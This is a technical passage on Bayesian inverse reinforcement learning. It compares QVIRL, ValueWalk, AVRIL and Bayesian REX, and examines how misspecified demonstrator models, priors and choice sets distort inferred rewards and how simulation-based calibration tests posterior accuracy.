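Bajgar and colleagues' method, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL), fits a distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. Like ValueWalk, it uses the inverse Bellman equation and so avoids forward planning.

This choice also makes the commuter's diagonal ridge easier to represent. Ordinary mornings determine the Q-value of walking from the stop but not the value of being on the road, so two independent normal distributions, one narrow and one wide, can describe the two values. Converting the distributions to rewards gives a setting-off reward and a road reward that are each uncertain but strongly correlated.

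Other Q-values do depend on one another, so QVIRL also learns their covariances. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation σ, and an embedding e, which is a short list of numbers. The covariance of two Q-values is

σσ′k(e,e′)

where k is a kernel, as in a Gaussian process prior, scaled to equal 1 for identical embeddings. The network can therefore learn which Q-values should rise and fall together.

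To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. It computes the exact mean and variance of the larger of the first two actions' Q-values and treats that maximum as normal. It then repeats the step with this maximum and the third action's Q-value, and so on for the remaining actions.

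Suppose two actions have independent Q-values with means of 6 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their maximum has a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The mean is above 6 because the second action sometimes turns out better. A simpler version of QVIRL uses the distribution of the action with the higher mean, which here has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Bajgar and colleagues found that this version works well in most cases and recommend it as a starting point for reimplementing the method.

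The reward is now a difference between normal variables, so its distribution is normal too. If the current Q-value has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ = 0.9, the reward has a mean of 7 − 0.9 × 6.2 = 1.4. If the current Q-value and the next state's maximum have a correlation of 0.8, the reward's standard deviation is 0.6. Ignoring their covariance would give 1.3, about twice as much.

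The likelihood needs another approximation, because the average of a softmax over normal Q-values has no closed form. For two actions, QVIRL divides β times the difference between the mean Q-values by

√(1 + 3β²v/π²)

where v is the variance of the difference, and then applies the softmax as usual. With β = 2 and a mean difference of 1, the better action has a probability of 88% if the difference is certain and about 75% if v = 2.

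QVIRL's training objective is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities minus the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. This divergence covers every state in a finite world, but in a continuous one QVIRL estimates it from the demonstrated states and, if possible, some additional ones. The estimate requires a new weight, also called λ, to balance the prior against the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues criticize AVRIL for depending on λ and write that QVIRL has no such parameter, but only the finite version lacks one. QVIRL's λ does play a different role from AVRIL's, since it doesn't tie the rewards to a single Q-function.

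The objective also differs from the ELBO, which averages the log-probability of the demonstrations. QVIRL averages each action's probability first and then takes the logarithm, so uncertainty about the Q-values can account for variation that comes from the demonstrator's randomness. In the left-right example with β = 2, suppose each reward has a standard normal prior and the demonstrator turns left 88% of the time over thousands of turns. The exact posterior concentrates around a reward difference of 1. QVIRL's objective is highest when the distribution over that difference has a mean of about 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.95, and more turns don't narrow it.

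### QVIRL in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues also ran QVIRL and AVRIL on the 100 random gridworlds they had used to check ValueWalk's calibration. They set AVRIL's λ to the value that had worked best on ten other gridworlds.

| Method | Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | Log density of the true reward | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals |
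|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | −2.43 | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | −2.44 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | −7.57 | 52.1% | 72.7% |

The distance is how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. QVIRL is much closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL is, and its log density differs from ValueWalk's by an amount within the standard error.

QVIRL's coverage of 90.1% doesn't by itself show that it learned much from the demonstrations. The true rewards came from the same normal distribution that the methods used as a prior, with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have a coverage of 90%. Its log density would be about −2.52 per state, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43. The demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 states, so they contained little information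 about most rewards. Data this sparse also can't show whether QVIRL's distribution narrows enough when the demonstrator returns to the same state many times. The table is still strong evidence that AVRIL is overconfident.

The policies provide better evidence that QVIRL did learn. For each method, Bajgar and colleagues computed one policy that maximizes the mean return and another that maximizes CVaR for the worst 10% of cases. The last two columns evaluate each policy on ValueWalk's posterior samples. Returns are on a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the optimal policy under the true reward, with standard errors after the ± sign:

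| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return under the posterior | CVaR under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
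| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

QVIRL's mean policy has a true return 4.6 lower than ValueWalk's, a difference of less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. AVRIL's mean policy does worse than acting at random.

Bajgar and colleagues write that optimizing CVaR improved the worst cases at the cost of a lower mean return for all methods, but the table only partly supports this. The improvements in CVaR for ValueWalk and QVIRL are 2.2 and 0.7, both well within error. Optimizing CVaR clearly lowered QVIRL's mean return, from 106.4 to 89.6, for almost no gain in CVaR. For AVRIL, it improved both measures. QVIRL's cautious policy also has a CVaR 12.4 lower than ValueWalk's, a difference of more than three standard errors, so QVIRL seems to represent the tail of the posterior less accurately than its centre. One likely reason is that a normal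 distribution can't represent the skew of some reward posteriors.

Bajgar and colleagues also developed ValueWalk, the reference in these tests, and wrote the version of AVRIL that did so badly. All three methods assumed the correct model of the simulated demonstrators, including the correct β.

### Larger environments and active learning

QVIRL also works where ValueWalk would be too slow. In Lunar Lander and in Highway, a simulated multi-lane road, it needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to match the demonstrator, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods performed as well once they had 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. Each QVIRL run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

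The hardest tests were two Atari games, which QVIRL learned from screen pixels. Each method was trained on 20 demonstrations. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that produces a single estimate of the Q-function, and behaviour cloning trains a classifier to copy the demonstrator.

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score | Log-likelihood, Pong | Log-likelihood, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
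| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL's scores don't differ significantly from IQ-Learn's in either game, or from AVRIL's in Space Invaders. Its advantage is in the log-likelihood of held-out demonstrations. However, both games normally offer six actions, so guessing at random would have a log-likelihood of −1.8 per action. If the figures in the table are averages per action, as their size suggests, all four methods predicted worse than random guessing. QVIRL was less overconfident than the others, but these results don't show that its probabilities are well calibrated.

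For active learning, Bajgar and colleagues combined QVIRL with Reward-EIG, which chooses demonstrations by how much information they are expected to give about the reward. In the gridworlds, QVIRL's queries were nearly as useful as ValueWalk's over 30 rounds, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did substantially better than random queries. Active learning is an informative test of a posterior because a learner can't choose good queries unless it can at least identify where it is uncertain about the reward.

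### Ranked demonstrations and frozen features

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had already inferred reward posteriors for Atari games by changing the data instead of the approximation. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. If R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, the probability of ranking τ₂ above τ₁ is

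exp(βR(τ₂)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

This requires no planning, because it compares what happened in two recorded games and not what the demonstrator could have done instead.

Bayesian REX works in three stages:

1. Train a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features. Its training tasks include predicting the next state, the action between two states, the time between two states, and which of two demonstrations ranks higher.
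2. Freeze the network and add up the features along each demonstration.
3. Use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the 64 weights of a linear reward, w·φ(s).

Suppose there are only two features, with totals of (3, 1) in one game and (1, 2) in another. The weights (0.8, 0.6) give returns of 3 and 2, so with β = 1 the first game has a 73% probability of being ranked higher. Evaluating another set of weights takes a few multiplications and doesn't require running the network again. With 12 ranked demonstrations, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample from ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics card.

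Policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games that Brown and colleagues tried. In Breakout, the average score was 391, while the best demonstration scored 32. The demonstrations were ranked by their true game scores, so the rankings contained no mistakes.

The samples can also reveal policies that exploit errors in the reward. The table compares the predicted returns of several policies with their true scores. The partly trained policies were trained on the true score, and the idle policies did nothing.

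| Game and policy | Predicted mean | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, optimized for the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, an idle player can survive until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps. If the reward includes a small bonus for every step, the bonuses add up to a high predicted return. The very low 5th percentile shows that the return is much lower under other plausible rewards. But in Breakout, the best policy is the riskiest by the same measure, because it reached parts of the game that no demonstration had shown. In Seaquest, the idle player's predicted return had a high mean and a high 5th percentile, although the player scored nothing. Adding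 one ranked game by an idle player corrected the prediction in Seaquest, and adding one game each by the idle and MAP policies corrected it in Breakout.

The posterior covers uncertainty in the weights but not in the 64 features. If the network has discarded something that matters to the demonstrator, no choice of weights can recover it, and the credible intervals do not reflect the omission. Brown and colleagues tested features from a network that had not been trained on the rankings. The resulting policies scored 0 in Enduro, a racing game, and less than 200 in Beam Rider, where the full set of training tasks led to scores above 5,000. They leave the problem of detecting missing features to future work.

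A few ranked demonstrations also contain less information than the same number of optimal ones. In small gridworlds, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had an average loss of 0.044 with two optimal demonstrations, while Bayesian REX had an average loss of 1.779 with two ranked demonstrations, which provide only one comparison. With 20 demonstrations of the kind each method was designed for, the average loss was 0.009 for ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

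### Ensembles

An ensemble is a simpler way to get a range of answers from neural networks. The user trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This needs no new theory and works with any method that produces a point estimate.

However, disagreement among ensemble members can differ greatly from posterior uncertainty. Suppose the commuter's road reward lies between −5 and 5, and each member fits the value that best explains three mornings of waiting. They all return −5, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty, although the credible interval is wide. Training each member on a random resample of the mornings doesn't help, because she waited on all three.

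Large networks disagree more than this because the data leave many of their weights undetermined. They tend to disagree most about unfamiliar states, which is useful, but the amount of disagreement depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, not on a stated prior. Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL outperformed an ensemble of IQ-Learn networks with few demonstrations in Lunar Lander and Highway. Their tests measured returns and predictions of actions, so they don't show whether an ensemble's intervals would contain the true reward as often as they should.

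### Uncertain rewards and random rewards

All these methods assume that the demonstrator has one fixed reward function, which the observer doesn't know. The reward itself could instead be random. Suppose dry and wet mornings are equally common, the commuter's road reward is −1 on dry mornings and −3 on wet ones, and she has to decide before she knows the weather. An observer who watches her for long enough can become certain that the average is −2, but the reward will still vary from one morning to the next.

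A Boltzmann demonstrator responds only to the average reward, so she behaves as if the road reward were always −2. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover the variation too. They have in mind data such as recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that acts as a reward signal and varies considerably between trials of the same task.

Most methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues apply this condition to every quantile of the return. If the demonstrator's return is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the learner's is 1 or 5, both average 3. But the learner's better outcome exceeds the demonstrator's by 1 half the time, so the violation is 0.5. The algorithm adjusts the distribution of rewards to reduce such violations, while the learner's policy maximizes a measure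 of risk that the user has chosen. In the main experiments, that measure is the average of the worst 5% of returns. The assumption about risk matters because the choices of a demonstrator who is indifferent to risk contain no evidence about how much her reward varies.

Wu and colleagues fit their reward distribution by maximizing an ELBO, as if it were an approximate posterior, but they also draw a new reward from it at every step, as if the reward were random. The distribution's spread therefore represents both the observer's ignorance and the variation in the reward. Separating the two would require a posterior over the parameters of the reward distribution. For the commuter, this posterior might put her average road reward at −2 ± 0.3 and the standard deviation of her reward from morning to morning at 1 ± 0.5.

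## What happens when the demonstrator model or the prior is wrong

An exactly computed posterior can still be misleading because it depends on an assumed demonstrator model and prior. Most of the simulated tests in earlier sections gave the learner the correct model and even the correct β. People rarely behave exactly as a model assumes, and collecting more data doesn't correct the mismatch.

### Growing more certain of the wrong reward

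Suppose the commuter dislikes the walk (road reward −2) but believes that the bus comes with probability 0.25 per step, when the true probability is 0.5. With β = 1, she waits on 38% of mornings. An observer who assumes that she knows the true probability expects her to wait on 74% of mornings if she dislikes the walk and 29% if she enjoys it. Her actual rate is closer to 29%, so each morning multiplies the observer's odds that she enjoys walking by about 1.3 on average. If the odds start even, they are typically 14 to 1 after ten mornings and 2,800 to 1 after thirty.

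In general, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward R that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's true action probabilities to those predicted under R. With several states, this divergence is an average weighted by how often the demonstrator acts in each one. If the model is correct, the divergence is zero at the true reward. In the example, it is 0.286 for the true reward and 0.021 for the wrong one, so after n mornings the log odds have shifted toward the wrong reward by about 0.265n. If the data keep coming from the same process, the posterior will eventually favour the wrong reward, even if the prior strongly favoured the true one.

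If the observer allows every road reward, the posterior concentrates around 0.14, a reward that predicts waiting on exactly 38% of mornings. After a thousand mornings, the 95% credible interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. The model fits these data perfectly, so the observer has no reason to doubt it based on them.

### An error in scale

Suppose a demonstrator chooses the better of two options 73 times out of 100. The true reward difference is 1 and the true β is 1. A learner who assumes β = 5 estimates the difference as

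log(73/27) / 5 ≈ 0.20

With a flat prior and the wrong β, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.11 to 0.29. The correct β would give an interval from 0.55 to 1.44, which contains the true value. Ten thousand choices would shrink the interval under the wrong β to about 0.19 to 0.21.

An error in the rationality parameter β is harmless if the learner only needs to know which option is better, because the scale of the inferred rewards can compensate for it. The error matters if the learner compares the difference in reward between the options with a quantity whose scale is fixed separately, such as a fee. Suppose the better option carries a fee of 0.5 and the true difference is larger than that. The fee is worth paying, but a learner that infers a difference below 0.5 would refuse.

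The same thing happens when some rewards are fixed in advance. A commuter with a road reward of −5 and β = 1 waits on 98% of mornings. An observer who fixes the stop reward at −1 and the arrival reward at 10, and assumes β = 5, infers a road reward of about −1.7. After the bus service cut, the observer would therefore advise her to walk, although under her true reward she should wait. Following this advice has a regret of about 1.2. Dividing all three true rewards by five would have explained her behaviour equally well and led to the right advice, but the observer had ruled that out by fixing two of them.

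### An error in the discount factor

A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 8 three steps later, since 0.5³ × 8 = 1. She picks each half the time. A learner who knows the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers a later reward of

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

The answer is the same for any positive β, because equal choice frequencies imply equal values. With β = 1 and 10,000 choices, the 95% interval runs from 1.32 to 1.43.

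Unlike the error in β, this one distorts some rewards more than others. The learner's estimate of the immediate reward is correct, but its estimate of the later one is almost six times too small. Suppose the learner must choose for her between 2 immediately and that same later reward after only one step. The later reward is worth 4 by her own discounting, but the learner values it at 1.2 and takes the 2.

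Observing choices with different delays can show that the model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the estimate. Suppose half the observed choices involve a delay of three steps and half a delay of one step, and the demonstrator has β = 1. She takes the later reward 50% of the time with the long delay and 95% with the short one. If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.9, no single reward produces both frequencies. The posterior concentrates near 2.6, where the predicted frequencies are 70% and 79%. After 10,000 choices, its 95% interval is only about 0.1 wide, even though the model fits neither kind of choice and the true reward is 8.

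### Learning the irrationality as well

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's biases together with the reward. However, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset if its only guide is a preference for simple combinations of the two. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite this impossibility result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

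Preferring simpler explanations of behavior doesn't help identify the reward. Someone who tries to maximize her return under reward R behaves exactly like someone who tries to minimize it under −R, so both explanations fit any amount of data equally well. The second adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes them. A third explanation is that the person has no preferences and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these actions. If human decision-making is complicated, this rule could be simpler than the true explanation.

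The result doesn't rule out learning a bias from a limited list. In the discounting example, the two delays determine both the later reward and the discount factor if the learner knows β, the immediate reward, and that the person discounts by a constant factor per step. The learner can't get these assumptions from the observed choices. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

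Hong and colleagues credit Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) with showing that a learner who knows the demonstrator's type of irrationality can infer the reward better from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one. For example, suppose a person chooses between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward three steps away, which the learner knows is between 2 and 10. A person who never errs and has a discount factor of 0.9 always waits, so her choice gives the learner no information about the later reward. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 waits only if the later reward is above 8, so her choice is informative, but only to a learner who knows how strongly she discounts.

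### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly but interprets it with the wrong model. They call a model robust to an error if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, rank all policies in the same order.

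| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong entropy weight |

If a demonstrator is distracted 12% of the time, whatever the stakes, a learner using the Boltzmann model still identifies her best actions but misjudges how much better they are. The learner fails to identify the best actions for the misinformed commuter, because she usually takes the worse action.

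None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or transition probabilities. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* left open whether, when the error is small, the inferred reward would at least rank policies similarly to the true reward. The 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed. Its distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and most pairs are about 0.5 apart. With any error in either parameter, the distance between the inferred and true rewards isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5.

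When the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, potential shaping can change the route it plans without changing the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator can go directly to her destination or stop halfway. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. Adding 89 to the reward for going to the halfway point and subtracting 100 from the reward for continuing doesn't change her behaviour, because 0.89 × 100 = 89. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the same change makes the detour worse by 1. Changes of 890 and 1,000 make it worse by 10. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with rewards that would lead the learner to plan different routes.

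Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem when the reward depends on the next state. In a gridworld by Skalse and Abate, an agent that tries to move right actually moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves and another could give −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal move, so both average 1. If the learner thinks the agent never slips, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalizes it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that no model whose policy can be derived from the optimal Q-values is robust to wrong transition probabilities.

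These are worst-case results. In the discounting example, a small error matters because the offsetting rewards are large. If the prior limits each change to 10, the value of the detour shifts by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

They also prove that no continuous model is robust to small changes in the policy itself. With β = 1, a demonstrator who prefers left by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers right by 0.01 goes left 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Their distance ignores the scale of the rewards, so this reversal counts as the largest possible error, even though choosing the wrong direction would lose only 0.01.

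### Do better models give better rewards?

Hong and colleagues studied maximum-likelihood estimates, the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable, and obtained a negative and a positive result. The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. They consider this case unlikely in practice because a driver would have to strongly favour the exact angles in the data over angles a tiny fraction of a degree away.

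For the positive result, they assume that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature at least c. If θ̂ is the inferred value, then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(true policy‖assumed policy)]

The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits, and both policies use the true reward. A better model therefore lowers the upper limit on the error, but the limit can be loose. In the example with β = 5 instead of 1, suppose the reward difference must lie between −1 and 1. With unlimited data the squared error is 0.64, but the theorem only guarantees that it is below 9.3. The range alone already limits it to 4.

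Hong and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding that even a tiny error in the discount factor is intolerable, but the two analyses make different assumptions about the possible rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, which rules out large offsetting rewards that could mislead the learner. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that two rewards can have similar parameters yet rank policies in opposite orders. The effect of a small modelling error therefore depends heavily on how far the prior or the choice of features has already narrowed the possible rewards.

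The experiments by Hong and colleagues fit their positive result. In three gridworlds, the demonstrator could go to a goal or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1, and the learner had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small differences between assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task in which the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. These demonstrators misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

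In another experiment, ten people flew Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A neural network learned to imitate the pooled flights, and its policy served as the true human behaviour. The reward learner modelled the human as a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. The inferred reward became more accurate as the mixture gave more weight to the human policy. This is encouraging, but the most accurate model in the series was correct by construction. Every experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter, which leaves little room for different rewards to explain the same behaviour.

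Cundy and Filan found a much larger effect with a full posterior. Their simulated taxi driver used habitual routes in a 5 × 5 grid, where up to five cells were free to enter, giving about 6.7 million possible rewards. As the number of observed trips grew, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gave the true reward a lower and lower probability, which was below 0.03 after five trips. A model that allowed for habits gave it 0.55, even though it had to infer which routes were habitual.

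The benefit was smaller for the Wikispeedia players. Allowing for habits raised the accuracy of distinguishing a player's target article from a random alternative by four percentage points, from 62% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%.

### Options the demonstrator didn't have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she considered both packs infers that she prefers flashy packaging and higher prices.

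Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that she prefers the flashy pack or the other one by 1 unit, and assumes β = 2. One purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability that she prefers it to 88%. After ten, the odds are about 500 million to one. But she never chose between the two packs, so her purchases contained no evidence about which she prefers.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from a set of options, and the robot inferred her reward as if she had chosen from a different set. The robot then followed the optimal policy for its posterior mean reward. Each row of the table averages 24 cases. Regret is relative to a robot that knows the person's options, so it can be negative.

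| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | 0.00 |
| No | Some extra | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't hurt the robot's policy. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, one of which had a regret of 24.7, half the total for that row. The worst inferences occur when the person's route is the worst of the options the robot considers. The robot then infers that she wants the opposite of what she wants. In one case, she chose the less bad of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long journeys.

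When the best route was available to the person, assuming too few options tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too many made it underconfident. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options when unsure. This advice would not help the shopper, because the robot's mistake was to include a pack she hadn't noticed. It also failed in another of their experiments, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, and its regret was 0.67.

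### Rewards the prior leaves out

If missing features or strict bounds give the true reward a prior probability of zero, the posterior concentrates on whichever permitted reward fits best. Suppose a walker's reward falls by 1 per kilometre and rises by 3 if the route is shaded. She can take a sunny route of 1 km, worth −1, or a shaded route of 2 km, worth 1. With β = 1, she takes the shaded route 88% of the time. A learner whose only feature is distance infers that she gains 2 per kilometre, which predicts the same 88%. In a town with no shade, it would send her on a 3 km route instead of a 1 km route, lowering her true reward by 2.

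If the prior excludes positive weights because people dislike extra distance, the posterior concentrates at zero, where the model predicts that she takes the longer route only 50% of the time. This stricter prior produces a less harmful estimate and a visible misfit, but the posterior still becomes narrow and excludes the true weight of −1.

Planning for the worst plausible reward doesn't solve the problem either. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the data. The guarantee requires the true reward to be in that set. In the discounting example, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows the demonstrator's indifference exactly is left with only one possible later reward, 1.37, so planning for the worst case is the same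 as planning for that reward.

One of the sets they consider relies on a weaker assumption, that the demonstrator loses at most t compared with the optimal policy, whatever form her mistakes take. The set contains every reward for which this holds. Suppose she chooses left 73% of the time and left is better by 1, so she loses 0.27 per choice on average. With t = 0.3, left could be better by up to 1.11 or worse by up to 0.41. This range includes the true difference of 1 and requires no assumption about β. With t = 0.2, the upper limit falls to 0.74, which excludes the true difference again.

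The drawback of the weaker assumption is that the range for t = 0.3 doesn't show which direction is better. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is to go left 73% of the time, as the demonstrator does. Following this policy protects the learner against a wrong model of her mistakes, but it also means repeating them.

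## Testing and repairing the calibration of a reward posterior

An observer who watches the misinformed commuter for a thousand mornings ends up with a narrow credible interval, a model that fits perfectly and the wrong reward. Checking the computation wouldn't help, because the computation is correct. Whether to trust a credible interval depends on three separate questions, which need different evidence:

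| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the algorithm compute the posterior that the model implies? | Comparison with an exact calculation or a trusted sampler; simulation-based calibration |
| Are the intervals calibrated if the model is true? | Simulation-based calibration; coverage counts on simulated demonstrators who follow the model |
| Are the intervals calibrated for real people? | Coverage counts on people whose true rewards are known |

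The agreement between PolicyWalk and ValueWalk in a small gridworld, for example, is evidence about the computation only.

### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that works for any algorithm that can produce posterior samples:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
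2. Simulate demonstrations by a demonstrator who has this reward and follows the assumed model.
3. Run the algorithm on the demonstrations and draw 99 independent samples from its posterior.
4. Count how many samples of a chosen quantity, such as the road reward, lie below the true value. This count is the rank of the truth.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the algorithm is exact, the true reward is statistically indistinguishable from the samples, so all ranks from 0 to 99 are equally likely and the histogram is flat. A single simulation shows very little, because a correct 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, and a faulty program whose intervals are far too wide will usually seem to succeed.

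The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. The table assumes that the exact posterior is normal:

| Computed posterior | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the middle fifth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Half as wide | 26% | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| Twice as wide | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| One standard deviation too high | 39% | 12% | 1% | 74% |

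An overconfident posterior produces a ∪-shaped rank histogram, because the truth too often lies below or above nearly all the samples. Autocorrelated samples also pile up ranks at both ends, so Talts and colleagues thin each chain first. If 10,000 samples are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, they would keep every 200th. In a linear regression, they found that a variational method was strongly biased, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed their test.

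The test takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole inference many times. At the speeds that Bajgar and colleagues measured with 144 states, a thousand runs of 100 effective samples each would take about 21 hours with ValueWalk and 285 days with PolicyWalk. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior also produces a flat histogram for every reward. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, detect this failure by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. Suppose we observe one of the two commuters, one who dislikes walking and one who enjoys it, on a single morning. With an exact algorithm, the true reward explains her action better than a sampled reward 20% of the time and worse 20% of the time, and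 the two rewards are the same otherwise. If the algorithm returns the prior, these figures become 36% and 14%, and the imbalance reveals the failure.

An algorithm can also be calibrated on average but not for the observed demonstrations. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests it on simulations that resemble the observed data. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, the user draws a reward from the computed posterior and uses it to simulate new demonstrations. The algorithm then infers the reward from both the observed and new demonstrations, and the user ranks the drawn reward among the resulting samples.

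### Counting coverage

A coverage count checks only one level, such as 90%, whereas simulation-based calibration in effect checks every level. At 90% coverage, a count over 100 independent intervals has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The count also averages over cells, so if one cell in ten is a goal, intervals that always contain the rewards of ordinary cells but never those of goal cells still have 90% coverage.

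*Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) describes how to estimate the coverage of approximate intervals and correct them. For the posterior in the table that is half as wide as it should be, the interval labelled 99.9% contains the truth 90% of the time, so the user can report it as a 90% interval. This restores coverage when the error comes from the computation, but it can't correct a wrong demonstrator model, because the simulations use the same model.

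### Predicting held-out actions

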